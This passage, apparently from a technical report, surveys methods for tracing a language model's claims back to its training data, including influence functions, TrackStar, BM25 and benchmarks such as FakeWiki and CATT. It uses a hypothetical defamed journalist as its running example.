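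Even with enough computing power, MAGIC can fail over a full pretraining run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the whole 30,518-step pretraining run of a model with just 86 million parameters. The gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, that compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, far above the largest number the usual 32-bit format can hold, which is about 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Capping the growth made all the scores finite, but they barely agreed with the results of retraining. MAGIC did work well over short stretches of pretraining, typically 100 steps for a slightly larger model.

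MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a document's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training set-ups aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest either altering the set-up, which must be done before training, or starting the calculation a few hundred steps into the run, which leaves out documents used before then.

Most of the methods that follow the training run but need less computation assume simple gradient descent, although developers usually train language models with a more complicated optimizer called AdamW. Deng and colleagues corrected for this and got much closer to the results of retraining. The remaining errors grew with the step size and with the amount of training still to come, so a page used early in pretraining is harder to trace than one used near the end.

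### Objections to the theory

Some critics doubt that influence functions would measure the right thing even with unlimited computing power. One objection is that the first step of the derivation assumes the model was trained until no small change to its parameters could lower the loss. Developers rarely train large models for that long. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the loss often has flat or downward-curving directions, where the formula breaks down. Damping makes the calculation possible again, but the result no longer estimates what retraining without the document would do.

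*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, accepts this and reinterprets the score as an estimate of how the trained model would respond if a sentence were given more weight. This is called the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, it describes adjusting the existing model to fit the reweighted data while keeping it close to its current state.

This interpretation is sound, but it doesn't directly address Voss's question, which is whether the model would have called her unreliable if it had never seen the blog post. How the finished model would change with more training on the blog post is only indirect evidence about that. MAGIC and other methods that follow the training run don't assume that training reached a minimum of the loss, so they answer the objection better when there is enough compute to run them and they are numerically stable.

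Another objection is that two training runs on the same data produce different models, because each run starts from different random parameters and shuffles the documents differently. If a new shuffle changes the probability of a claim more than removing a document does, retraining once without the document reveals little about its influence. On this view, attribution can describe only a document's average effect over many runs.

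Ilyas and Engstrom reply that researchers can hold the starting parameters and the order of the documents fixed. They can then ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data, which has a definite answer. That seems the right question for someone with a complaint about a particular chatbot.

However, influence scores calculated for one model may not apply to any other. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in training runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of at most 0.09. These were tiny models learning arithmetic, and larger ones may be more consistent. If they aren't, knowing which pages influenced this year's chatbot would be little help in identifying those that influence next year's, even if the company trained both on the same text.

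The most important objection for Voss is that removing one document at a time misses the combined effect of a group. Suppose the model gives "is an unreliable journalist" a probability of 30%. Removing either the blog post or the reworded copy would lower it to 29%, but removing both would lower it to 10%. Each document seems to add only one percentage point, although together they add 20. An influence function can't detect this because its score for a group is just the sum of its members' scores.

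Lee and colleagues trained a model on web text mixed with arithmetic in several formats, including worked examples. The influence scores of the worked examples averaged close to zero because the helpful and harmful ones nearly cancelled out. Yet when the team removed all of them from a later stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the team instead removed the same number of random blocks. The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, which may explain part of the gap.

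Ilyas and Engstrom found that adding up documents' scores predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data very well, though less well as they removed more, up to 20%. But a random 1% will almost never contain every copy of one accusation, so this result doesn't cover Voss's case. It would be better to remove every document that repeats the accusation against her and retrain, even though retraining is expensive. A search for her name could find most of these documents.

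### The largest runs so far

By late 2026, researchers had applied these methods to very large models and to a fairly large training set, but apparently never to both at once.

| Work | Largest model | Text scored |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, TrackStar | 8 billion parameters | All 160 billion tokens of the training set |
| Heo and colleagues, compressed EK-FAC | 32 billion | Examples from fine-tuning only |
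| Lee and colleagues, MAGIC | 86 million for a full run | The whole pretraining run, without usable scores |

The largest model, a Qwen model with 110 billion parameters, is bigger than any in the table. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran EK-FAC and two simpler methods on it, using four processors. This was a speed test on 512 sequences of 512 tokens, about as much text as two novels. In their comparison with actual retraining, the largest model was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and the 512 sequences were shorter.

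The largest training set searched by calculating influence in published work appears to be the one Chang and colleagues used in 2024. Olmo 3's pretraining set has 37 times as many tokens. Companies may have searched larger sets without publishing the results.

Researchers who work with bigger models usually score only part of the training data. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 when they applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters. Sampling is common even for small models. Sindlinger and colleagues used models the size of GPT-2 and scored samples of about 5 million sentences, because scoring the full corpus would have taken too much computation.

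A sample may be good enough for studying how models learn grammar or arithmetic, since thousands of documents teach the same thing, but it's a poor way to find one page about one person. A random sample of 5 million documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data would have about a 1 in 770 chance of including the blog post about Voss. Some researchers use a keyword search to choose which documents to score. This search would keep the blog post but probably discard the media-bias essay.

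## How accurate is tracing on large training sets?

Most accuracy figures for influence methods come from small tests that use a few thousand documents in place of the full training set. The main exception is still the 2024 evaluation of TrackStar by Chang and colleagues, which covered an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training text, C4.

The queries were 5,415 facts from T-REx, a collection of simple facts matched to sentences in Wikipedia. Each fact became an unfinished sentence, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and the methods had to trace the answer, "USA". Each method returned ten passages per fact. C4 has no labels showing which passages support which facts, so a separate language model judged the passages.

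In the table, a higher tail-patch score means that the returned passages had more effect on the model.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | MRR | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Embedding search | 82.6% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| TrackStar without curvature correction | 39.3% | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| The same, also without scaling to unit length | 1.5% | 0.003 | 0.04% |

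BM25 was clearly better at finding support, although the judging was imperfect. The researchers checked 200 passages by hand and found that 13% of those marked as supporting did not support the fact, and 11% of those marked as non-supporting did. The percentages in the first column are probably somewhat too high for every method, because any of the ten passages for each fact could be wrongly marked as supporting, but this can hardly explain a gap of 33 points.

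Yet TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's.

### Why both results can hold

BM25 suits short facts because the query contains two names, and a page that contains both often states how they are connected, at least when the names are rare.

A page that states a fact may hardly change the model. If the model already knows that Munich is in Germany, another sentence saying so produces almost no gradient, because there is little left to learn. A passage that never states the fact can still make the answer more likely. For example, text that repeats the word "English" makes the model more likely to answer "English" to any question about a language. Among TrackStar's top passages, 62% contained at least part of the answer's name, but many of these didn't state the fact.

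The tail-patch test gives TrackStar a built-in advantage over BM25 because it is close to what TrackStar calculates. TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients at the finished model, and the tail-patch score measures the effect of one gradient step from that same model. Berdoz and colleagues checked the score against full retraining and concluded that it was a meaningful measure of influence. They also found that random training samples got the lowest scores, as they should. These findings support the score but don't show that it works equally well for an 8-billion-parameter model.

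The gap between support and influence may be narrowing. TrackStar got better at finding supporting passages as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as each model trained for longer. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on documents that state a fact. If so, TrackStar might do better on a current model than it did in 2024, though no comparable test on a larger model seems to have been published.

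### From 300 distractors to 19.6 million

Earlier tests of fact tracing gave each method a short list of candidates. When Chang and colleagues repeated one of these tests with 300 distractors per fact, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.401. Its MRR fell to 0.001 when they gave it all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in T-REx. In this larger test, TRAK put a supporting sentence in the top ten for about one fact in a thousand, and training on the sentences it chose made the right answers slightly less likely.

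Tracing gets harder as the training set grows, largely because the right document has more distractors to outrank. Suppose a method ranks the right document above 99% of the distractors. The document comes fourth when there are 300 distractors but roughly 196,000th when there are 19.6 million, which is too low for a reader to reach. To make the top ten in the larger set, the document would have to outrank all but about one in two million distractors.

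TRAK also has faults that didn't show up in the small test. It doesn't scale gradients to unit length, and the type of gradient it uses works badly for language models. TrackStar reached an MRR of 0.365 on the same 19.6 million sentences.

TrackStar did almost as well on C4 as on T-REx, although C4 has nearly 19 times as many candidates and they are much longer. This is probably because C4 repeats many facts often, while T-REx has an average of only 2.5 correct sentences per fact. When the two names in a fact appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages supported the fact. The size of the training set seems to matter less than the number of distractors for each supporting document.

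This would make it hard to trace the remark that Mara Voss is unreliable, which only two documents support. If those two were among the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data, there would be about 250 times as many candidates per supporting document as in the T-REx test.

### Training with and without the evidence

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence more directly, by removing the evidence for facts and training new models without it.

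The researchers used 7,731 facts from a multiple-choice benchmark called BEAR, which phrases each fact in three ways, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". Each question had between 5 and 60 possible answers. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three phrasings. They trained one model on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Both models had about 356 million parameters. To give the models a fair chance of learning each fact, the researchers considered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences.

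For each fact that a model had learned, the researchers deleted every sentence that named both entities, such as Paris and France. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted the sentences that named it alone. This removed 0.6% of the sentences in the Common Corpus data and 1.2% of those in Wikipedia. They then trained models from scratch on the rest.

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
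|---|---|---|
| Facts with enough evidence | 601 | 3,221 |
| Learned by the original model | 113 | 659 |
| Of these, still right after the deletion | 61 (54%) | 398 (60%) |
| Of these, wrong after the deletion | 52 (46%) | 261 (40%) |
| Wrong before the deletion, right after it | 30 | 158 |

After the evidence was deleted, the new models still answered correctly on more than half of the learned facts. In a multiple-choice test, a model can often pick the right answer from weak clues, and some remained because the deletion left in sentences that named only a very common entity, such as France, and missed names written in unexpected ways. A right answer may also have become much less probable but still ranked first. The result therefore shows that the new models could answer correctly without the deleted sentences, but not that those sentences had no influence.

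The last row of the table shows that the new models got 30 and 158 facts right that the originals had got wrong, although deleting text should not teach a model anything. One cause is that deleting sentences about Warsaw makes a model less likely to answer "Warsaw" to questions about other capitals, so it can correctly answer "Prague". The researchers also trained each model only once and shuffled the sentences differently for each, so some of the 52 and 261 losses are probably due to chance differences in training.

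Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods on these lost facts because the deleted sentences seemed to have mattered for those facts. For each fact, a method had to rank the deleted sentences together with 5 million others. They scored the methods by Precision@10, the share of the top ten sentences that named both entities. Every fact had at least ten such sentences, so a perfect method could have scored 100%. The best result was 35% for the Common Corpus model and 26% for the Wikipedia model. The same methods did much better with grammar, reaching 86% for sentences like "There are few cars".

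Even 35% overstates the accuracy of tracing. The 5 million other sentences were about 3% of each training set, so the full set would have contained many more distractors. A sentence also counted as a success if it contained both names, even if it didn't state the claim. "She flew from France to the Paris of the East" would count for the claim that Paris is the capital of France.

TrackStar was the most accurate method for facts, and K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, was nearly as accurate. Of the top ten K-FAC sentences the team examined for the Wikipedia model, 66% named only one of the two entities in the fact and 19% named both. Some sentences asserted the same relation about something else, such as the capital of a different country. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the total and usually contained one of the right names.

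The researchers attribute these fragments to scaling gradients to unit length, which gives great weight to a single name in a very short text. For Voss, the same effect would produce a list full of bylines and photo captions.

### Why BM25 wins some tests and loses others

Jiao and colleagues found that most influence methods beat BM25 in the factual part of their benchmark, DATE-LM. This seems to contradict the TrackStar results, but they argue that earlier tests were unfair because the supporting documents shared so many words with the queries.

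To remove that advantage, they fine-tuned models on 5,473 short examples, some of which they had made false in a consistent way. For example, they changed the answer from Italy to Canada in about half of the examples whose answer was Italy. One altered example said that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. The models then began to answer "Canada" to other questions whose right answer was Italy, including one about where a man had died. The test was whether the methods could find the altered examples responsible.

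BM25 has few useful word matches here, because a sentence about a man's death and a sentence about cheese share only the word "Canada", which also appears in true statements about Canada.

Jiao and colleagues also ran the older kind of test, based on the facts that Akyürek and colleagues used in 2022, with supporting examples in the training set and no alterations. The table compares the two tests for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. LESS is a gradient method designed for choosing fine-tuning data. Representation similarity is a simpler baseline that compares the model's internal state on two texts without using gradients.

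| Method | Recall@50, ordinary facts | Recall@50, altered facts | False answers left after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.866 | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 0.370 | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Gradient similarity at unit length | 0.257 | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.036 | 0.491 | 23.0% |
| Raw gradient product | 0.013 | 0.226 | 32.5% |

BM25 went from first place to fourth with the same model and two training sets of similar size, so scale isn't needed to explain the disagreement with the TrackStar study. The two tests define a correct answer differently. Chang and colleagues counted a passage as correct if it supported the claim. In DATE-LM, the example about cheese is correct because it influenced the model by helping to teach it a false habit, even though it doesn't support the claim about the man's death.

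Influence methods didn't score highest in every DATE-LM comparison. The raw gradient product scored below BM25 on the largest model, and representation similarity scored close to the best gradient method. DATE-LM ran EK-FAC only on the two smaller models because it required too much computation on the largest.

The last column of the table comes from retraining. For each altered entity, the researchers removed the ten examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and asked the questions that had always produced the false answer. Removing the examples chosen by gradient similarity left 1% of the answers false, compared with 27% for BM25. The researchers don't report what happens after removing ten random examples, so comparing the methods with each other is safer than interpreting the size of each drop.

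Retraining also supports the TrackStar result on ordinary facts, without relying on the tail-patch score. On the largest model, LESS found almost none of the supporting examples that BM25 found. But when Jiao and colleagues removed the top ten examples chosen by LESS and retrained, the model answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% after removing BM25's choices. The examples LESS chose had more effect on the model's answers, although they rarely stated the facts.

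BM25 also did worse than the influence methods on facts in the study by Sindlinger and colleagues, but for a different reason. The researchers ranked each sentence by its score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, for example "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is in Germany". With BM25, the points for "Paris" cancel out, so the ranking favors sentences that mention France and not Germany. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers used only the right answer.

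Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflict over BM25 to benchmarks that differ in several ways at once, in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. That seems right, so someone looking for pages that say what the chatbot said should start with BM25, while a developer deciding what to remove from the training data has good reason to calculate influence as well. However, the evidence for using influence this way comes from a training set of 5,473 examples, with roughly 60 behind each false habit, and finding two documents among billions is much harder.

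### Errors in following the training run

Methods that follow the training run avoid one weakness of influence functions, but their estimates still contain errors. Deng and colleagues measured these errors by leaving one document out of a single training step, repeating the rest of the run, and recording the actual change in the loss on a test example. They then calculated the correlation between the ranking of documents by actual change and the ranking by estimated change. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

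The largest model tested was Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a set of instructions. The existing method, which assumes simple gradient descent, reached a correlation of 0.156 at the largest step size and 0.330 at the smallest. Correcting for AdamW raised these to 0.276 and 0.665. The best corrected result for GPT-2 was 0.842.

Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that the effect of a small change is linear at each step. Rounding and other hardware effects contributed little. The correlations come from short runs, so they are weak evidence of accuracy in pretraining, which takes far more steps and usually larger ones.

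Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each document without retraining. Its estimates correlated with the actual errors at 0.83 to 0.89. If this holds for larger models, developers could attach a warning to the least reliable scores, which would help anyone blamed for a claim on the basis of a trace.

### Facts and models outside the tests

The fact-tracing tests all use short, encyclopedia-style facts. T-REx and BEAR include facts about people, such as birthplaces and occupations, but the main scores combine these with facts about cities, companies and countries. Most of the subjects are prominent enough to appear in Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues also left out facts with fewer than ten sentences of evidence, which would exclude most of the information on the web about a private person. Claims such as "was convicted of fraud" and "is an unreliable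 journalist" don't resemble typical test items, and the second has no agreed right answer.

The models are small by current standards, too. Sindlinger and colleagues cite one study of larger models, in which Laura Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported the facts were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases, and few people would read 500 documents to trace a chatbot's claim about them.

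Searches for supporting text have been run on much larger training sets than influence methods have. *InfiniSearch* (2026) describes a way to search the 4.6 trillion training tokens of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 without needing a verbatim match. In a case study of an answer about vicarious trauma, the documents it found were on average more relevant than those from OLMoTrace. This is encouraging, but the case study covers only one answer about a well-documented subject, so it doesn't show how often the search would find a single blog post about a court reporter.

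## What happens when the source was reworded or repeated?

In the Voss example, only two documents support the remark that she is unreliable. A claim about someone in the news usually has many more. A newspaper prints a story, an agency sends it to other papers, and bloggers and forum users summarise it or argue about it. Suppose a regional paper had reported the reader's complaint about Mara Voss and fifty pages had repeated the report, a few word for word and most in different words.

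Developers remove many word-for-word copies before training, as the Olmo team did. Rewordings tend to survive because the software detects copies by their shared wording. An exact-string search is therefore least likely to connect the remaining pages with each other.

### Pages that a model rewrites before training

Many developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. *BeyondWeb* (2025) says they do this because new, information-dense web text became very scarce once training sets reached trillions of tokens. Developers can ask a model to write new text from scratch, or have it rewrite an existing page, which *BeyondWeb* calls source rephrasing.

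*RePro* (2025) describes a rephrasing process in which a model receives a page and an instruction and writes a new version. A filter then scores the originals and the new versions for quality, and the developers train on the highest-scoring pages from both groups. Because the filter scores a page separately from its rewording, it could discard a clumsy blog post and keep the polished version. A model trained on the result would learn the complaint about Voss without being trained on the blogger's original post.

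*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters that trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its developers generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the training mix. About 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web pages, an amount equal to 38% of the training total.

One page can also produce several rewordings. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA applied five prompts to good but not top-quality pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. It also translated pages from nine languages into English and rephrased some of the text again. A Polish article about Voss could therefore reach the model as an English rewording of a machine translation.

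Other developers reuse NVIDIA's collections. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports training several times on the rewritten text and leaving out the large pools of medium-quality pages. The training data for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes 5.4 million machine-written summaries of court cases. Court cases name people, and a short summary can easily omit that a charge failed.

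When a source was reworded for training, tracing a chatbot's answer back to it takes two steps. The first is to find the rewording in the training data. An ordinary web search can't find it because it was never on the web, but anyone can search the rewritten text if the developer publishes it, as NVIDIA has done with its court summaries. The second step is to find the original page. This is easy if the developer recorded which page each rewording came from. Otherwise, someone has to match them by content.

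### Renaming and exact matches

Even small changes can defeat a search for exact strings. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* with computer code, which programmers often copy while renaming its parts. They cut fragments from 100,000 pieces of code. In each fragment, they gave every word of more than three letters that occurred more than twice a 20% chance of being replaced throughout by a random string. They then searched for the original code with OLMoTrace's method, which relies on word-for-word matches, and with their own system.

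The system first uses embedding search to choose 100 candidates. It then cuts the fragment and the candidates into overlapping runs of five characters, converts each run to a number, and keeps a sample of these numbers as a fingerprint. It ranks the candidates by how much their fingerprints have in common with the fragment's. A new name changes only the numbers for the runs that touch it, so most of the fingerprint stays the same.

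| Length of fragment | MRR, OLMoTrace | MRR, embeddings and fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 0.261 | 0.105 |
| 15 tokens | 0.314 | 0.350 |
| 60 tokens | 0.443 | 0.896 |
| 480 tokens | 0.673 | 0.993 |

OLMoTrace does better on the shortest fragments, which rarely contain a renamed word. In a longer fragment, each new name breaks the match, leaving short strings that also occur in many other files. The comparison may favor the newer system slightly, because its scores, unlike OLMoTrace's, seem to include unaltered fragments. But raising the chance that a name is replaced from 10% to 60% lowered the newer system's average MRR by only 0.04, so including them can't explain a gap of 0.45 at 60 tokens.

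Prose is probably harder to trace than these figures suggest. Renamed code keeps its structure, but writers who reword a news story change most of the other words as well as people's names.

### Invented articles and altered questions

Li and colleagues built a test called FakeWiki to measure how well other methods work on reworded text. Three language models wrote 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist, so a model can't have learned their contents anywhere else.

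Each article has paraphrases, which keep its facts but change the wording, and other versions that put the key facts in a different setting. It also has "anti-documents", distractors that keep the topic, the name and much of the wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer questions about the article. For the complaint about Voss, an anti-document might be a page about her career, written in the same style as the blog post, that doesn't mention her mistakes.

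The researchers trained nine models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on this text. They then asked five short questions about each article, in five ways, and had each method trace the answers. They scored the methods by Recall@10, the share of answers for which a method's top ten results included any valid version of the right article.

| Way of asking | Best search baseline | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
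|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words swapped for unrelated ones, with a key | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Question surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect question | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average of all five | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

On the four altered kinds of question, the best baseline averages about 33%, SteerFuse 36% and the trained ranker 46%.

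SteerFuse combines each candidate document's embedding-search score with a second score computed from inside the model. It runs the model on the document and averages the model's internal state over the document's tokens to get one list of numbers. For the answer, it adds up the lists that the model's last layer uses to score each of the answer's tokens. The second score measures how similar the directions of these two lists are. If they are similar, pushing the model's internal state towards the document's list should make the answer more likely.

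Most of SteerFuse's accuracy comes from the embedding search. Combining the embedding score with the score from inside the model gained an average of only 2 percentage points over using the better one alone. The score from inside the model helped most when words in the question were swapped, but SteerFuse still did worse on those questions than the best baseline.

The trained ranker is a small neural network that converts an answer and a document into lists of numbers and compares them by cosine similarity. Depending on the model, its input is the model's internal state, ordinary text embeddings or both. Li and colleagues trained it on answers whose sources they knew, raising the score of the right document and lowering the scores of others, including the anti-documents, so the ranker learned to match facts as well as topic. They tested it on articles they had left out of the ranker's own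 training.

The ranker's advantage over search is hard to judge. Li and colleagues compared it with the best of eleven baselines for each model and way of asking. Nobody could make that choice in practice without knowing the answers, so the baseline looks better than it is. But none of the eleven was BM25, which might have done well on plain questions because it suits rare words such as invented names.

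The ranker also needs thousands of answers with known sources, and nobody has those for the pretraining data of a commercial chatbot. It was trained and tested on the same kind of anti-documents, and it searched thousands of documents instead of billions.

The results for indirect questions are the most worrying for people like Voss. Someone may learn what a chatbot says about Voss only after a stranger asks it which local reporters to avoid, and even the trained ranker found a correct document for fewer than one in five indirect questions. Some of these failures may come from the models rather than the tracing methods, because a model that handles an indirect question badly may give an answer that its source doesn't contain.

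### Fifty documents for one fact

In FakeWiki, a method gets full marks if its top ten includes one correct document, so extra copies can only make the task easier. Yu and colleagues instead tested whether a method can find every document that teaches a fact. Their benchmark, CATT, changes one property of the training data at a time.

In the main test, Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fifty invented functions. Each function returns the same invented value whatever number goes in. A second language model wrote the training documents in seven styles, including a tutorial, a reference page and a cheat sheet. The number of documents per function, N, ranged from 1 to 50. The questions used phrasing that appeared in none of these documents, such as "The output of f2(67) is".

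The score is Recall@N, here the share of a function's N documents that appear in the method's top N results. Some versions of the test also include one distractor for each real document. Each distractor is a single line that copies the question's phrasing and ends in the right value, but is about a different function. The equivalent for Voss would be a line calling another reporter "an unreliable journalist".

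| Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC | EK-FAC with distractors | BM25 with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

Repetition lowered recall for both influence methods. TRAK's fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. A random ranking would score 0.02 at every N without distractors, so a change in the chance score doesn't explain these drops. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero at every N.

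These results may come partly from how Yu and colleagues trained the models. They kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so a model was trained on a document 200 times when it was the only one for its fact, but only 4 times when there were fifty. Each of the fifty probably had a weaker effect. In pretraining, a model may be trained on a page only once, however many other pages repeat it, so repetition could have a different effect there.

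BM25 barely suffered because every relevant document contains the function's unique name.

### Evidence lost in the average

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to how influence methods score a document. The methods average the scores of its tokens, although only a few tokens may contain the evidence.

Suppose 6 of an article's 240 tokens state the claim that Voss is unreliable. If those 6 score 1 each and the rest sum to zero, the article's average score is 6/240 = 0.025. A 12-token distractor with one token scoring 0.6 and the rest summing to zero averages 0.6/12 = 0.05, so it ranks higher. Yu and colleagues call this dilution. The numbers are made up, but the lengths are close to those in CATT.

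The loss function adds to the problem. For a token to which the model gives probability p, the usual loss is −log p. Yu and colleagues replace it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). As p changes, the slope of the usual loss is −1/p and that of the log-odds loss is −1/(p(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other gives:

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p/(1 − p))

The usual gradient includes a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a token. This factor is 0.5 when p is 50% but only 0.01 when p is 99%, so the better the model has learned a claim, the less weight the gradient gives to the tokens that state it. Using log-odds removes this factor. In CATT, this change moved one document from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500.

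Yu and colleagues also changed the averaging, so that only a document's ten highest-scoring tokens count. In a test with distractors and fifty documents per fact, the raw gradient product had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, using log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and the two together raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the CATT tests, the combination added 35 to 72 percentage points.

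These averages include some failures. TrackStar improved only from 0.03 to 0.13 in the tests with distractors. Another part of CATT, which seems closer to ordinary writing about a person, teaches invented rules for sorting everyday objects, such as that luggage with a red strap goes to a certain queue. On that part, both changes together raised EK-FAC from 0.19 to 0.55, but BM25 scored 1.00.

The result also appears to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that TRAK's gradients, which are also based on log-odds, work badly for language models. The results may differ because TRAK, unlike Yu and colleagues' method, multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of its tokens, which brings back much of the factor that log-odds removes.

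### How far the correction carries over

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a benchmark they hadn't designed, the collection of Wikipedia facts that Akyürek and colleagues used in 2022. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for these facts and retrained the model. The same number of examples were labelled as stating one of the 50 facts. Models retrained on all the data answered 86% of the questions correctly. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each removal.

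| Examples removed | Original method | With log-odds | With log-odds and top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 8 | 40 | not applicable |
| EK-FAC's choices | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Choices of the raw gradient product | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| BM25's choices | 15 | not applicable | not applicable |
| All examples labelled as stating the facts | 9 | not applicable | not applicable |

Using log-odds helped all three influence methods find examples that mattered to the model. Counting only the top ten tokens made little difference, perhaps because these training examples are single sentences, with less irrelevant text to dilute the evidence.

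Surprisingly, removing every example labelled as stating the facts (last row) lowered the model's accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples that EK-FAC chose with both changes lowered it by 46 points, though they included just 28% of the labelled examples. Part of that drop was a side effect. The same removal lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts of the same kinds, because some of the removed examples had taught the model what a typical answer looks like. If the same were true of Voss, a complete list of the pages that criticise her would explain only part of why the model calls her unreliable.

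### Which of the fifty pages is the source?

In all these tests, the researchers decide in advance which documents a trace should return. That is harder when fifty pages repeat one report about Voss, because the right answer could be the first report, all fifty pages, or the group as a unit.

Voss may care most about the first report, because the accusation began there and a correction there might do the most good. But that report may not be in the training data. It could be behind a paywall, its publisher could have deleted it, or the developers could have kept a copy from another site instead. The model would then have learned the claim entirely from copies, and retraining without the first report would change nothing, even though the copies would not exist without it. Tracing methods are meant to find the documents that influenced the model, and an influence score doesn't indicate which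 page came first.

A developer who wants to remove the accusation from the training data needs to find all fifty pages, because a model can learn the accusation again from any that remain. If the top ten results were all correct pages, the FakeWiki measure would count that as complete success, even though forty pages would still be missing.

For most other purposes, it is most useful to report the pages as a group, partly because removing them one at a time hides their combined influence. A reader also learns more from "fifty pages, apparently based on one newspaper report" than from a list of ten of their addresses, because fifty copies of one report are only one piece of evidence against Voss, and a list can make them look like more.

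Deciding which pages belong in the group takes judgement. Software can match near-identical pages, but two reporters at the same hearing may independently write similar stories, which would count as two pieces of evidence. Gurioli and colleagues had a similar problem with code, and left heavily reworked fragments out of their test because such a fragment may transform one source or generalise over many, in which case it has no unique source. A short verdict such as "is an unreliable journalist" could also lack a unique source, because a model might form it from dozens of pages that describe particular mistakes.

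Finding the origin of a repeated claim is mostly ordinary newspaper research. Publication dates, bylines, agency credits and links show who copied whom, and web archives may still hold a page that its publisher has deleted. A machine rewording can lose all of these clues, which makes its connection to the original page very hard to reconstruct. Developers could preserve that connection by storing the page's address with each rewording.

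## What if no document makes the claim?

None of the six documents in the Voss example supports the claim that Mara Voss "was convicted of fraud", but the model produces it. A model can produce such a claim by generalizing from a name or a type of person, combining facts from several documents, linking a person to a crime mentioned near their name, or learning an accusation from text that denies it.

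### Guessing from a name

A model that has learned nothing about a person can still get a plausible answer from the name. Alemayehu is an Ethiopian name and Addis Ababa is Ethiopia's capital, so a model that links the two will often be right. This may explain what Chang and colleagues found when they traced a model's claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a California professor who shares his first name. The second, a reader's comment on a song, contained "Alemayehu" and "Addis Ababa" but had nothing to do with Shumye.

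Several other traces look similar. For the answer that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, the top passage was a family record of a Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849. For the answer that Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in Paris, the top passage was about a different Jean-Baptiste, who had turned a Stanley Kubrick film into animated GIFs. Chang and colleagues suggest that when the model doesn't know a person, it may fall back on associations, such as between names and nationalities. Their data fit this, because passages that match only part of a name turn up more often for rarer facts. But they didn't retrain the model without those passages, so this is still a hypothesis.

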